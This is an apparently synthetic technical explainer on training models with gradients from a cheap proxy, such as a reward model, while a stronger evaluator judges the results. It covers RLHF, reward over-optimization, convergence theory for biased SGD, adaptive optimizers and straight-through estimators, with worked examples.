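# Training on gradients from a proxy model when a stronger model judges the outcome

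## One model gives the gradient, another gives the score

Training on a proxy gradient means adjusting a model in directions that come from one function, the proxy, and judging the result with another, the evaluator. The evaluator may be a large language model, a laboratory instrument, a compute-intensive simulation or a person, and its score counts as the outcome. The proxy is easier to run and resembles the evaluator without matching it. For example, chatbot developers train a language model against a small learned scorer, then ask people or a stronger model whether the answers improved. Whether such training produces a model that the evaluator scores highly depends on how the two functions differ and how often the evaluator's scores inform the training.

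### Losses, gradients and backpropagation

A neural network computes an output f(x) from an input x by means of its parameters θ, a long list of adjustable numbers. A loss measures how bad the outputs are. In the standard form that *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives, the loss E(θ) adds up, over all training examples, some measure of the gap between the network's output and the desired answer, often the squared distance. The gradient ∇E(θ) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

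θ(next) = θ − η∇E(θ)

Here η is the step size. Summing over every example at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch. The estimate is noisy but correct on average. Descent stops at a stationary point, a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero.

Backpropagation gets all the derivatives from one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass computes the output. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer and reuses the numbers from the forward pass. Together, the two passes take a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once, however many parameters there are. One could also find the gradient by nudging each parameter in turn and running the network again, but that takes an extra run per parameter,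 and large networks have billions of parameters.

According to the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025), one can take the gradient for granted once the loss is differentiable with respect to the parameters. But much of what people want from a trained model is not differentiable in this way.

### Scores for text

Language models need a little more vocabulary. A policy is a model regarded as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. A reward model r(x, y) gives a response a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe: take a language model, add a small output layer that produces one number, and fit it to comparisons between pairs of responses. The fit assumes that the probability of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which squashes any number into the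 range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then looks for the policy that maximizes

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

The usual optimizer is a policy gradient. It samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, subtracts a baseline such as the average score of the other responses, and multiplies the difference by the gradient of log π(y|x). Responses above the baseline become more likely and those below it less likely. The method never differentiates the scorer, so the scores could come from a person and the update would still follow, on average, the gradient of that person's expected score. In RLHF, then, the proxy gradient is a policy gradient computed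 from the proxy's scores. In other settings, the proxy supplies actual derivatives. Calling both a "gradient" tends to hide that they fail in somewhat different ways.

### Why the evaluator does not supply the gradient itself

Sometimes the score has no usable derivative. The number of images a classifier gets wrong stays constant under tiny changes to the parameters and then jumps, so practitioners minimize a smooth loss instead. Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach (2023), in *Two Losses Are Better Than One*, count this among the oldest uses of a surrogate in statistics and machine learning. The same problem arises with a physical device. One can measure its output, but the chain rule needs equations, and these are only a model of the device.

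More often, the stronger model takes too much compute to use throughout training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, compared two kinds of scorer on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer notices small changes in content and ignores changes in style. A leading reward model of the time picked the better answer in 46.6% of cases, slightly below chance. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, did so in 78.9%. Xu and colleagues nevertheless considered it impractical to have such a judge score every response during training. Both models are now old, but a judge of this kind still needs more compute because it has to write out its reasoning, while a reward model reads the text once and outputs a number. Engineers have had the same problem with simulations. Alexandrov, in *On Managing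 the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO*, says that using high-fidelity models repeatedly inside an optimization loop takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Woodworth and colleagues add two other obstacles, which are that robots are slow and can break things, and that the law restricts the use of private data.

Sometimes the evaluator is a person. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1, occasionally more than $10, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, a hundred thousand comparisons would cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model.

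"Evaluator" and "proxy" are roles, and the same model can fill either. A strong judge is the evaluator when it grades a policy trained with a small reward model, but it is a proxy when we really care about what people think. Even scores that look objective can be proxies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that unit tests for code are inherently incomplete, and that automatic checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer.

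### Five ways for the evaluator to enter the update

At one extreme, the evaluator only measures results. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models by policy gradient, each against 13 different reward models, and scored the results with ArmoRM, a reward model they had kept out of the 13. ArmoRM's scores didn't change any parameters. An evaluator used this way can reveal that training has gone wrong, but the run continues unless somebody stops it.

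The evaluator can also take over the forward pass and leave the backward pass to the proxy. In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021) built a classifier for seven spoken vowels from laser pulses and a crystal that doubles the pulses' frequency, with five optical stages and about 250 adjustable physical parameters. The real optics computed each output, and so determined the error, while a digital model of the optics supplied the derivatives. The device reached 93% accuracy. When the digital model did both passes and the experimenters copied the finished parameters onto the device, accuracy peaked at about 40%, although Wright and colleagues describe the model as remarkably accurate. They attribute the gap to small simulation errors that compound from stage to stage, whereas a real forward pass supplies the correct intermediate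 values every time. According to the review *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024), the proxy's gradient should still point in roughly the same direction as the true one.

In standard RLHF, the evaluator provides training data for the proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model, so they could measure the evaluator's score throughout optimization. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimized policies against them. The evaluator's preferences therefore affected the policy only to the extent that the proxy had learned them. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and later fell.

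An evaluator can instead decide whether to accept each step. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, a 1998 paper on engineering design by Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, uses a fast, approximate model to choose a change to the design within a limited radius. The slower, more accurate model then computes its own objective at the new design, and the optimizer keeps the change only if that objective has fallen. The radius shrinks if the actual improvement is less than about a tenth of the predicted improvement, and grows if it is more than about three quarters. As presented, the method also requires the approximate model to match the accurate one in value and slope at the current design, so the evaluator still has to supply some gradients.

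Finally, the evaluator can correct the proxy's gradient. Woodworth and colleagues write L for the evaluator's loss, L̂ for the proxy's, and g for a noisy gradient of L at the current parameters w₀. Each update approximately minimizes, over w,

L̂(w) + ⟨g − ∇L̂(w₀), w − w₀⟩ + ‖w − w₀‖² / 2η

The middle term is the correction, and the last term keeps the step short. At w₀ the proxy's slope cancels and leaves exactly g, so the evaluator sets the update's initial direction. The proxy contributes only its curvature, which is how its slope changes as w moves away from w₀. One application is medical scans, where images are plentiful but each label takes a trained technician's time. For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, the curvature at given parameters does not depend on the labels. The proxy can therefore use made-up labels, and each update needs as little as one real label.

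Real systems combine these approaches. Xu and colleagues, for instance, use the reward model for pairs where its uncertainty is low and the strong judge for the rest. The judge's verdicts go directly into the policy gradient.

### A one-dimensional example

The simplest example of the problem has a single parameter x. Let the evaluator's loss be ½x², which is lowest at x = 0, and the proxy's loss ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1. A lower loss means a better score. The true gradient is x and the proxy gradient is x − 1.

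Training starts at x = −2 and follows the proxy. Each step closes a fixed fraction η of the remaining distance to 1, so after t steps x = 1 − 3(1 − η)ᵗ. With η = 0.1 the run looks like this:

| Step | x | Proxy's loss | Evaluator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| 5 | −0.77 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| 10 | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.48 |
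| limit | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The proxy's loss falls throughout training. The evaluator's loss falls from 2 to 0 as x approaches zero, then rises to 0.5, where training stops. When x is below zero, both gradients are negative, so a step that lowers either loss increases x. Between 0 and 1 the gradients have opposite signs, so every step that improves the proxy's loss makes the evaluator's worse. That stretch is over-optimization, which Lambert defines by the true objective improving and then deteriorating while the optimizer works on the proxy.

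The bias is the proxy gradient minus the true gradient, which is (x − 1) − x = −1 for every x. Averaging over more examples shrinks the random errors of stochastic gradient descent, but averaging a million copies of x − 1 still gives x − 1. Lambert applies the same distinction to preference labels, with the rule of thumb that labels from people are noisy with little bias, while labels from AI models are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces only the noise. In the example, the bias leaves training at a distance of 1 from the evaluator's optimum. This distance is the error floor, and further steps do not reduce it.

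### What "it works" can mean

People who report that training on a proxy works may mean that the evaluator's score improved at first, as it did, by a lot, in the example. But an early improvement shows little, and it depends on the starting point as much as on the proxy. From x = 0.5, the same proxy makes the evaluator's loss worse at the first step.

They may mean that training ends near the evaluator's optimum. How near is near enough depends on the application. A final loss of 0.5 is much lower than the starting loss of 2, but much higher than the 0.001 available at step 10. If the proxy's minimum lay at 0.1 instead of 1, the final loss would be 0.005, which would be low enough for many purposes. Wright and colleagues' 93% is roughly this kind of success. It shows that the device performed well after training, but not whether the exact gradient would have made it better.

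Or they may mean that training ends exactly at the evaluator's optimum. This sense is closest to what Alexandrov and colleagues prove, though, as usual, they guarantee only a stationary point of the evaluator's objective, which need not be its best point overall. In the example, this fails for every starting point and step size, because the proxy gradient at x = 0 is −1, which moves x away from the optimum. Convergence theorems give the conditions the bias must meet to prevent this.

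A falling loss early in training is poor evidence about where the run will end. In the example, a run that starts at x = 2 still stops at x = 1, even though the evaluator's loss falls at every step, from 2 towards 0.5, with no rise to indicate a problem.

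## When a biased gradient still reaches the evaluator's optimum

In the one-dimensional example, training ended at x = 1 because the proxy gradient kept moving x after the evaluator's loss had reached its minimum. Many biased gradients don't cause this problem. Engineers routinely round gradients to a few significant digits when training large language models. Rounding also biases the gradient, but the models turn out about as well as they would have without it. Whether a bias keeps training from reaching the evaluator's optimum depends on how the bias changes as the true gradient shrinks.

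### Relative and absolute bias

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, analysed stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with an update made of three parts. Write f for the evaluator's loss and x for the list of parameters. Each step is

x(next) = x − η(∇f(x) + b + n)

where ∇f(x) is the true gradient, b is the bias and n is noise that averages to zero. The bias can differ from place to place. All that Ajalloeian and Stich assume about it is a limit on its length:

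‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇f(x)‖² + ζ²

The double bars denote the length of a vector, and m lies between 0 and 1. The first term is the relative bias, which must shrink as the true gradient shrinks. The second, ζ², is the absolute bias, which can remain where the true gradient is zero.

Rounding error is almost purely relative. *A Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Optimizers under Floating-point Quantization* (Tang, Li and Zou, 2025) considers bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps seven binary digits after the leading one. Rounding a number to this format changes it by less than 1% of its size, however small it is, as long as it stays within the format's range. A gradient rounded this way has m below 0.0001 and ζ² = 0. In the one-dimensional example, by contrast, the bias is −1 everywhere, so m = 0 and ζ² = 1.

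### What one step does to the evaluator's loss

The theory rests on a modified version of the descent lemma, a standard result about how much a single step must lower a loss. It needs the loss to be smooth, which means that some number L limits how fast the slope can change. For any two points x and y,

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

The angle brackets multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. Leave the noise out for the moment, write g = ∇f(x) + b for the proxy gradient, and let y be the point after one step, x − ηg. Then

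f(x − ηg) ≤ f(x) − η⟨∇f(x), g⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖g‖²

If the step size η is at most 1/L, then Lη² is at most η, and the right-hand side is no more than

f(x) + (η/2)(‖g‖² − 2⟨∇f(x), g⟩)

The bracket is an incomplete square. It equals ‖g − ∇f(x)‖² − ‖∇f(x)‖², and g − ∇f(x) is just the bias. So

f(x − ηg) ≤ f(x) − (η/2)(‖∇f(x)‖² − ‖b‖²)

If the bias is shorter than the true gradient, a step of this size lowers the evaluator's loss, whichever way the bias points. When the bias is longer, the step may still help, because the lemma's condition is based on the worst direction the bias could take. Between x = −1 and x = 0 in the example, the bias is longer than the true gradient, but every small step lowers the evaluator's loss because the bias points towards the optimum.

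Putting in the limit on the bias, and restoring the noise, gives the form that Ajalloeian and Stich use:

average f(next) ≤ f(x) − (η/2)(1 − m)‖∇f(x)‖² + ηζ²/2 + η²Lσ²/2

Here σ² is the part of the noise variance that does not depend on the gradient. If the noise also grows with the gradient, the largest permitted step is smaller than 1/L.

### The error floor

Now add this inequality up over T steps. The evaluator's loss cannot fall by more than F₀, the gap between its starting value and its lowest possible value f*. After some rearranging, the squared true gradient, averaged over the run, is at most

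2F₀/(ηT(1 − m)) + ηLσ²/(1 − m) + ζ²/(1 − m)

Longer training shrinks the first term and smaller steps shrink the second. Neither affects the third, ζ²/(1 − m), which is the error floor measured in squared gradient norm. Ajalloeian and Stich show that no better general result is possible. If the bias is as large as the limit allows and points directly opposite the true gradient, training stops where the two cancel. At that point ‖∇f‖² = m‖∇f‖² + ζ², so ‖∇f‖² = ζ²/(1 − m).

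With ζ² = 0 there is no floor, and m only slows training. Any ζ² above zero creates a floor, which m raises by a factor of ten at m = 0.9.

A small gradient is a roundabout way to describe success, since what people want is a good score. To get from one to the other, Ajalloeian and Stich add the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It holds if there is some μ > 0 with

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f*)

at every x. In words, the loss must be steep wherever it is far above its best value, so the only flat places are the best ones. A bowl satisfies it, and so do some functions that are not bowl-shaped. Replacing the squared gradient in the descent lemma with 2μ(f(x) − f*) turns it into a statement about the gap F = f(x) − f*. Without noise,

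F(next) ≤ (1 − ημ(1 − m))F + ηζ²/2

Each step removes a fixed fraction of the gap and adds a fixed amount back. After many steps the gap is at most ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)).

The example meets both floors exactly. Its evaluator's loss, ½x², has L = 1 and μ = 1. With m = 0 and ζ² = 1, the theoretical floors are 1 for the final squared gradient and 0.5 for the final loss. Training stops at x = 1, where the squared true gradient is 1 and the loss is 0.5.

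The theory is much less informative about the loss during training. After ten steps at η = 0.1, it guarantees only that the loss is at most about 1.02, while the actual loss is 0.001. The run passes close to the optimum because of its starting point and the direction of the bias, and a worst-case bound can't account for either. These theorems can therefore show that a proxy has a floor and how bad that floor can be, but they can't be used to decide when to stop training.

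The floor grows with the square of the disagreement. If the proxy's minimum lies at d instead of 1, the final loss is ½d². *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation* (2025) contains a similar model, in which repeated experiments follow a surrogate metric whose optimum is in the wrong place. The loss in that model is quadratic in bias but only linear in measurement noise, which is a reason to prefer less biased metrics as a system approaches its best. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) applies the biased-SGD bound to training reasoning models on preferences. Each step contributes an error equal to the squared bias plus ηL times the variance. Since step sizes are usually small, it makes sense to accept a fair amount of noise to remove a little bias.

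Gradient noise can also hide the error floor caused by bias. Ajalloeian and Stich ran SGD on a ten-dimensional least-squares problem and added a constant to every gradient. A small constant made a visible difference only when the gradients were otherwise noiseless. With noise, the runs levelled off at a higher error, which was set by the noise. Someone watching such a run would conclude that the bias was harmless and discover otherwise only after reducing the step size.

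### Why a fixed proxy usually leaves a floor

Suppose that ζ² = 0 and m < 1 everywhere, so the squared length of the bias is at most m‖∇f‖². Where the true gradient ∇f is zero, the bias is zero too, and so is the proxy gradient. Where the proxy gradient is zero, the bias cancels the true gradient and therefore has the same length. Then ‖∇f‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖², which is possible with m < 1 only if ∇f = 0. The proxy and the evaluator therefore have the same stationary points.

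This is a very strong requirement. If the proxy's optimum is not a stationary point of the evaluator's loss, no m below 1 can bring ζ² down to zero. At the evaluator's optimum the true gradient vanishes and the whole proxy gradient is bias, so ζ² must be at least the squared length of the proxy gradient there, which is 1 in the example. Training that converges to the proxy's optimum then ends where the evaluator's gradient is nonzero. Removing the floor requires changing the proxy during training or correcting its gradient with information from the evaluator.

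Sharing stationary points with the evaluator's loss f does not guarantee that a proxy loss will lead training to the evaluator's optimum. For example, −f has the same stationary points as f, but gradient descent on −f increases f at every step.

A proxy and an evaluator sometimes agree on what a perfect output is and differ only on how to grade imperfect ones. For example, if a network is large enough to fit every training example exactly, the same parameters minimize both squared error and absolute error. A learned scorer of chatbot answers, however, need not agree with a human reader that any answer is perfect, and there is no reason to expect its errors to vanish on the answers people like best. It seems safe to assume a floor for such a scorer, but how high that floor is remains an open question.

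That depends partly on how one measures the disagreement. *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* (2025) lists three measures, which are the distance between the two optima, the largest gap between the two objectives, and the bias of the gradient. In the one-dimensional example, the distance between the optima and the gradient bias are both 1, but the gap between the objectives is |x − ½|, which has no upper limit.

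### Gradients at an angle

A relative bias can be large without preventing convergence. Suppose the proxy gradient always makes an angle φ with the true gradient and is rescaled to cos φ times the true gradient's length, which minimizes the error for that direction. By Pythagoras, the error's length is sin φ times that of the true gradient, so m = sin²φ and ζ² = 0. Any angle under 90° gives m < 1, so training can converge.

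The bound on the squared gradient contains the factor 1/(1 − m) = 1/cos²φ, so the number of steps that guarantees a given result grows by the same factor. If the proxy gradient keeps its full length, the same calculation limits the step size to cos φ/L.

| Angle | m | Steps, as a multiple of those for the true gradient | Largest step size at full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.87/L |
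| 60° | 0.75 | 4 | 0.50/L |
| 80° | 0.97 | 33 | 0.17/L |
| 85° | 0.992 | 132 | 0.09/L |
| 89° | 0.9997 | about 3,280 | 0.02/L |

A round bowl, with loss ½(x² + y²), shows what happens. The true gradient points straight away from the centre, and a step of size 1 along it reaches the minimum at once. Now turn every gradient by the angle φ. One step multiplies the loss by

1 − 2η cos φ + η²

At 80°, the best step size is 0.17 and the loss falls by 3% a step, so it takes about 150 steps to reach a hundredth of its starting value. The parameters spiral slowly inwards. With a step size above 0.35, the factor multiplying the loss at each step exceeds 1 and the parameters spiral outwards. At 90° the factor is 1 + η², so the loss rises whatever the step size, and beyond 90° each step starts out uphill.

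This bowl is a little artificial as a model of a proxy, because no fixed loss function has a gradient that is turned by the same angle everywhere. Such a rotation has to come from a procedure whose directions are not the gradient of any loss, such as an approximate backward pass. But the same algebra applies to a common technique. When many machines train one network together, sending whole gradients between them is slow, so engineers sometimes send only the k largest of the d entries and replace the others with zeros. The result is a projection of the gradient, so its length is exactly cos φ times that of the full gradient, with cos²φ at least k/d. Ajalloeian and Stich tried this on ResNet18, an image classifier, keeping 1% of the entries in each layer, which allows an angle of up to 84°. Training still reached the same error as with full gradients, though more slowly. Keeping a random 1%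 instead was slower still and would have needed many more steps. They used momentum, which their theorems do not cover, so the experiment supports the general picture more than the exact rates.

For convex losses, Vernimmen and Glineur (2025), in *Worst-case convergence analysis of relatively inexact gradient descent on smooth convex functions*, prove convergence for every δ below 1 when the step size is at most 2/((1 + δ)L), and show that the guarantee fails for larger steps. Here δ is the largest ratio of the bias to the true gradient, which equals √m. A step size that works well with exact gradients can therefore work poorly with inexact ones. At δ = 0.2, a step of 1/L does nearly as well as it would without error, while 1.65/L, which speeds up exact descent, does much worse.

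For one range of step sizes, Vernimmen and Glineur conjectured which function was the worst case but did not prove it. Zhao (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Extremizer for Relatively Inexact Gradient Descent*, proved the conjecture with an explicit function of two variables and showed that no function of one variable is as bad. In one dimension, an error smaller than the gradient can change the gradient's length but not its direction. One-dimensional examples, including the one above, therefore understate the harm relative bias can do.

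Older proofs often require a more accurate gradient than this. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (Gao and Sener, 2022) requires the bias to be less than half as long as the true gradient, which in the rotation example means an angle under 30°. Larger angles below 90° slow convergence but don't prevent it, so a threshold like this one reflects the method of proof.

A small angle between the proxy gradient and the true gradient is weak evidence that training will reach the evaluator's optimum, unless the angle stays small until the end. A constant bias barely changes the gradient's direction while the true gradient is large, but determines more of it as the true gradient shrinks. An angle of 20° measured early in a run therefore doesn't limit how far from the optimum training may stop.

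### A bounded bias that drives training away

A floor at least suggests that training ends somewhere. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example in which it does not. The evaluator's loss is a version of the Huber loss, a bowl whose sides turn into straight lines:

h(x) = ½x² + ½ when |x| ≤ 1, and |x| otherwise

Let the proxy gradient be h′(x) − 2, so that the bias is −2 everywhere and ζ² = 4. The slope of h never exceeds 1, so the proxy gradient never exceeds −1, and every step increases x by at least η. Both x and the evaluator's loss therefore go to infinity from any starting point and at any step size.

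This violates no theorem, because the floor for the squared gradient is 4 and the actual squared gradient never exceeds 1. The PL condition fails because the slope on the straight sides stays at 1 while the loss grows without limit, so no positive μ can work. Clipping, a common safeguard that shortens updates that are too long, would not help because these updates are short and point the wrong way.

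The proxy gradient in this example is the gradient of h(x) − 2x, which keeps falling as x grows. A reward model that gave a little extra credit for each additional sentence, with no upper limit, would have the same fault. With a bias of −½ instead of −2, training would have stopped at x = ½, where the evaluator's loss is only ⅛ above its minimum. The parameters diverge when the bias outweighs the evaluator's gradient far from the optimum. Many losses and scores flatten out there, so a bias that looks small near the starting point may be too large later.

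### Direction instead of distance

A limit on the length of the bias also counts errors that a smaller step size would correct. If a proxy gradient points in exactly the right direction but is three times as long as the true gradient, its bias is twice as long as the true gradient, and m would have to be 4. A trainer could still get exact gradient descent by using a third of the step size.

Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, compared eight conditions from the literature, including that of Ajalloeian and Stich, and proposed a ninth that is weaker than all of them. They call it biased ABC. With E for the average over the noise, and q for a constant that they call b, it has two parts:

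⟨∇f(x), E g⟩ ≥ q‖∇f(x)‖² − c

E‖g‖² ≤ 2A(f(x) − f*) + B‖∇f(x)‖² + C

The first line requires the proxy gradient to agree with the true gradient in direction, up to an allowance c. The second limits its length. Both are necessary. For example, the reversed gradient −∇f satisfies the second line, but gradient descent that uses it in place of ∇f moves uphill.

For the gradient that is three times too long, q = 3 and B = 9, and every other constant is zero. The largest permitted step, q/(LB), is then 1/(3L), as it should be. For a full-length gradient at 80°, q = 0.17 and B = 1, which gives the step size in the table above. The constant A allows the updates to grow with the loss. Demidovich and colleagues need this for schemes that sample training examples with unequal probabilities, which the earlier conditions do not cover.

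The floor is now c/q in squared gradient, or c/(μq) in loss under the PL condition, apart from a term that shrinks with the step size. This more general bound can be looser. The one-dimensional example satisfies the first line with q = c = ½, which gives a loss floor of 1, twice the true value. Biased ABC allows the length of the proxy gradient to vary more, but if c = 0, the true gradient must still be zero wherever the proxy gradient averages to zero, so training cannot settle anywhere that the evaluator's loss has a slope.

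### Adaptive optimizers

Hardly anyone trains a language model with plain SGD. The usual optimizers, such as Adam and RMSProp, divide each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. This helps when parameters have very different scales, but it also changes the direction of the update.

A small example shows why this matters for a proxy. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 1) and the proxy gradient is (−0.1, 1). They are 77° apart and m is 0.96, so a small enough step of plain gradient descent lowers the evaluator's loss. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every parameter by the same amount, which gives the direction (−1, 1). That is 117° from the true gradient, so the evaluator's loss goes up. A sign error in a small entry of the proxy gradient therefore does almost no harm under SGD but a good deal under Adam. This makes it more useful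 to measure the angle on the update the optimizer applies than on the raw proxy gradient.

The theorems for adaptive methods mostly concern absolute bias. In *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024) proved that Adagrad and RMSProp approach a stationary point at the usual rate, plus a term for the bias, provided individual updates stay bounded. That term is constant if the bias is, but if the bias shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) after n steps, the rate is the same as with unbiased gradients. Consistent with this, in least-squares runs with Adagrad, a constant bias continued to affect the results, and shrinking the bias faster than n^(−1/4) made no noticeable difference.

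Surendran and colleagues also trained an image-generating model, using a gradient estimate whose bias falls as it uses more random samples. The schedule that raised the number of samples fastest needed the fewest steps, but one that raised it more slowly finished sooner because its steps took less computation. A crude gradient is therefore fine early in training, as long as it keeps improving. In *Convergence of Multi-Level Markov Chain Monte Carlo Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, Godichon-Baggioni, Lang and colleagues (2026) reduce the bias with less computation. Their estimator occasionally takes a long run of samples and uses it to correct the short ones. The bias is inversely proportional to the length of the longest permitted run, while the average computation grows only with the logarithm of that length. They prove the usual convergence rate, up to logarithmic factors, for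 Adagrad and for AMSGrad, a close relative of Adam.

For methods with momentum, which average recent gradients, *Convergence of Momentum-Based Optimization Algorithms with Time-Varying Parameters* (2025) likewise allows a bias at every step only if it eventually approaches zero. Tang and colleagues cover rounding errors in the gradients, the parameters and the optimizer's own running averages. To keep the usual convergence rate over T steps, the relative error must be of order 1/T² for Adam, but can be as large as order 1/√T for Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the update to each matrix of parameters. Even for Adam, the number of binary digits needs to grow only with the logarithm of T, because each extra digit halves the rounding error.

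In these results, using more samples or more digits reduces the bias, but a frozen reward model's bias is already fixed by its training. For a constant bias, the theorems for adaptive methods give no stronger guarantees than those for SGD.

### Do the premises hold for neural networks?

Strictly speaking, smoothness fails even for tiny networks. A network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, trained to return the input unchanged, has loss ½(uv − 1)² on an input of 1. The curvature in the u direction is v², which is unbounded, so no single smoothness constant L works everywhere. *Power of Generalized Smoothness in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) analyses clipped SGD with a bounded bias under a weaker condition, which lets the curvature grow with the gradient. This network violates that condition too, because the gradient is zero wherever uv = 1 but the curvature there is still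 unbounded.

This is probably the least serious of the problems. The proof uses L only along the steps that training takes, and L is finite there if the run stays within a bounded region, at least if the network has no kinks. In practice, L caps the step size. Engineers already find that cap by trial, since a step size that is far too large makes the loss visibly diverge.

The limit on the bias is a more serious matter, since m and ζ² have to hold wherever training goes. Strictly, the proof needs them only at the points visited. Leave out the noise and the limit altogether, add up the descent lemma as it stood before the limit went in, and the result for a step size of at most 1/L is

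average ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2F₀/(ηT) + average ‖b‖²

with both averages over the run. This assumes nothing about the proxy. Anyone who can occasionally afford a true gradient can estimate the last term and see how much of the floor the proxy may be responsible for. But they learn it only for the path already taken, and the path depends on the proxy. A reward model learns from one collection of answers, and optimization then favours whichever answers it scores highly, including those it overrates.

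Engineers who optimize designs against a frozen learned model have the same difficulty. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) argues that the model must be accurate in the region that optimization reaches, and that freezing it does not keep the search out of regions where it is inaccurate. Such a loss of accuracy could explain the rise and fall of the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but a constant bias could explain it equally well, as the one-dimensional example shows. We therefore cannot tell from the shape of the curve alone whether the proxy became less accurate during optimization.

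A small gradient can be a misleading measure of success. In the two-parameter network, the gradient is zero at u = v = 0, where the output is always zero and the loss is ½. The PL condition therefore fails, and the theorem about the loss no longer applies. The theorem about the gradient still applies within a bounded region, but a run that stalled at this point would count as a success by its measure.

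For language models trained by policy gradient, the measure can be emptier still. Consider one prompt and a finite list of possible responses, with one adjustable number per response that raises or lowers its probability. The derivative of the expected score with respect to the number for response y is

π(y)(r(y) − average r)

where r is now the evaluator's score. If the policy puts nearly all its probability on a single response, the average score is nearly that response's own score, so its derivative is close to zero. The derivatives for the other responses are close to zero as well, because their probabilities are. This holds whether the favoured response is the best on the list or the worst. A proxy that confidently picks the wrong answer can thus bring the true gradient almost to zero, and the evaluator's score may be as low as it can go.

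## Straight-through gradients: the real output with a substitute derivative

Quantization shrinks a neural network by storing its numbers with so few bits that each can take only a handful of values. People will run the quantized network, so its loss is the one that matters. But weights of 1.2 and 1.21 may both round to 1, in which case changing one to the other leaves the loss the same. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the thresholds between levels, where the output jumps and has no derivative. A binary unit, which outputs 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise, has the same problem. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along the path from the loss back to each parameter, so one rounding step on the path makes the product zero.

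The straight-through estimator applies the rounding step in the forward pass, so the network's output and error are the true ones. In the backward pass, it replaces the step's zero derivative with a substitute, often 1, as if the step had passed its input through unchanged. This produces a coarse gradient. The evaluator is the loss of the quantized network, and only the substitute derivative comes from a proxy. Wright and colleagues divided the two passes in the same way to train their optical classifier.

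*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the perceptron, a single layer of binary units that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s. Its learning rule replaces the binary unit's derivative with that of the identity function, which is 1. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton extended this to networks with several layers. A year later Yoshua Bengio, Nicholas Léonard and Aaron Courville proposed a variant that uses the derivative of a smooth S-shaped curve. Some later versions set the substitute derivative to zero when the input is far from the threshold.

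### One unit by hand

Take a unit with a single weight w, stored at full precision, whose output Q(w) is w rounded to the nearest whole number. Let the target be 0.3, so that the loss is ½(Q(w) − 0.3)². The best available output is 0, with a loss of 0.045, while an output of 1 gives 0.245. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss is

(Q(w) − 0.3) × Q′(w)

Since Q′(w) is zero, ordinary gradient descent never moves. The straight-through estimator sets Q′(w) to 1, which leaves the actual error, Q(w) − 0.3. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at w = 1.205, training goes like this:

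| Step | w | Output | Coarse gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.205 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 0.505 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.245 |
| 11 | 0.435 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.045 |
| 13 | 0.495 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.045 |
| 14 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.245 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.045 |

Training reaches the best output at step 11 but doesn't stay there, because the coarse gradient is still −0.3 and moves the weight back over the threshold. From then on, the unit outputs 1 on three of every ten steps. Smaller steps keep w closer to 0.5 but don't change that proportion, because downward moves of 0.7η have to balance upward moves of 0.3η. The output averages 0.3, which is the target, but no single value of w produces that output. The loss averages 0.105, more than twice the best value.

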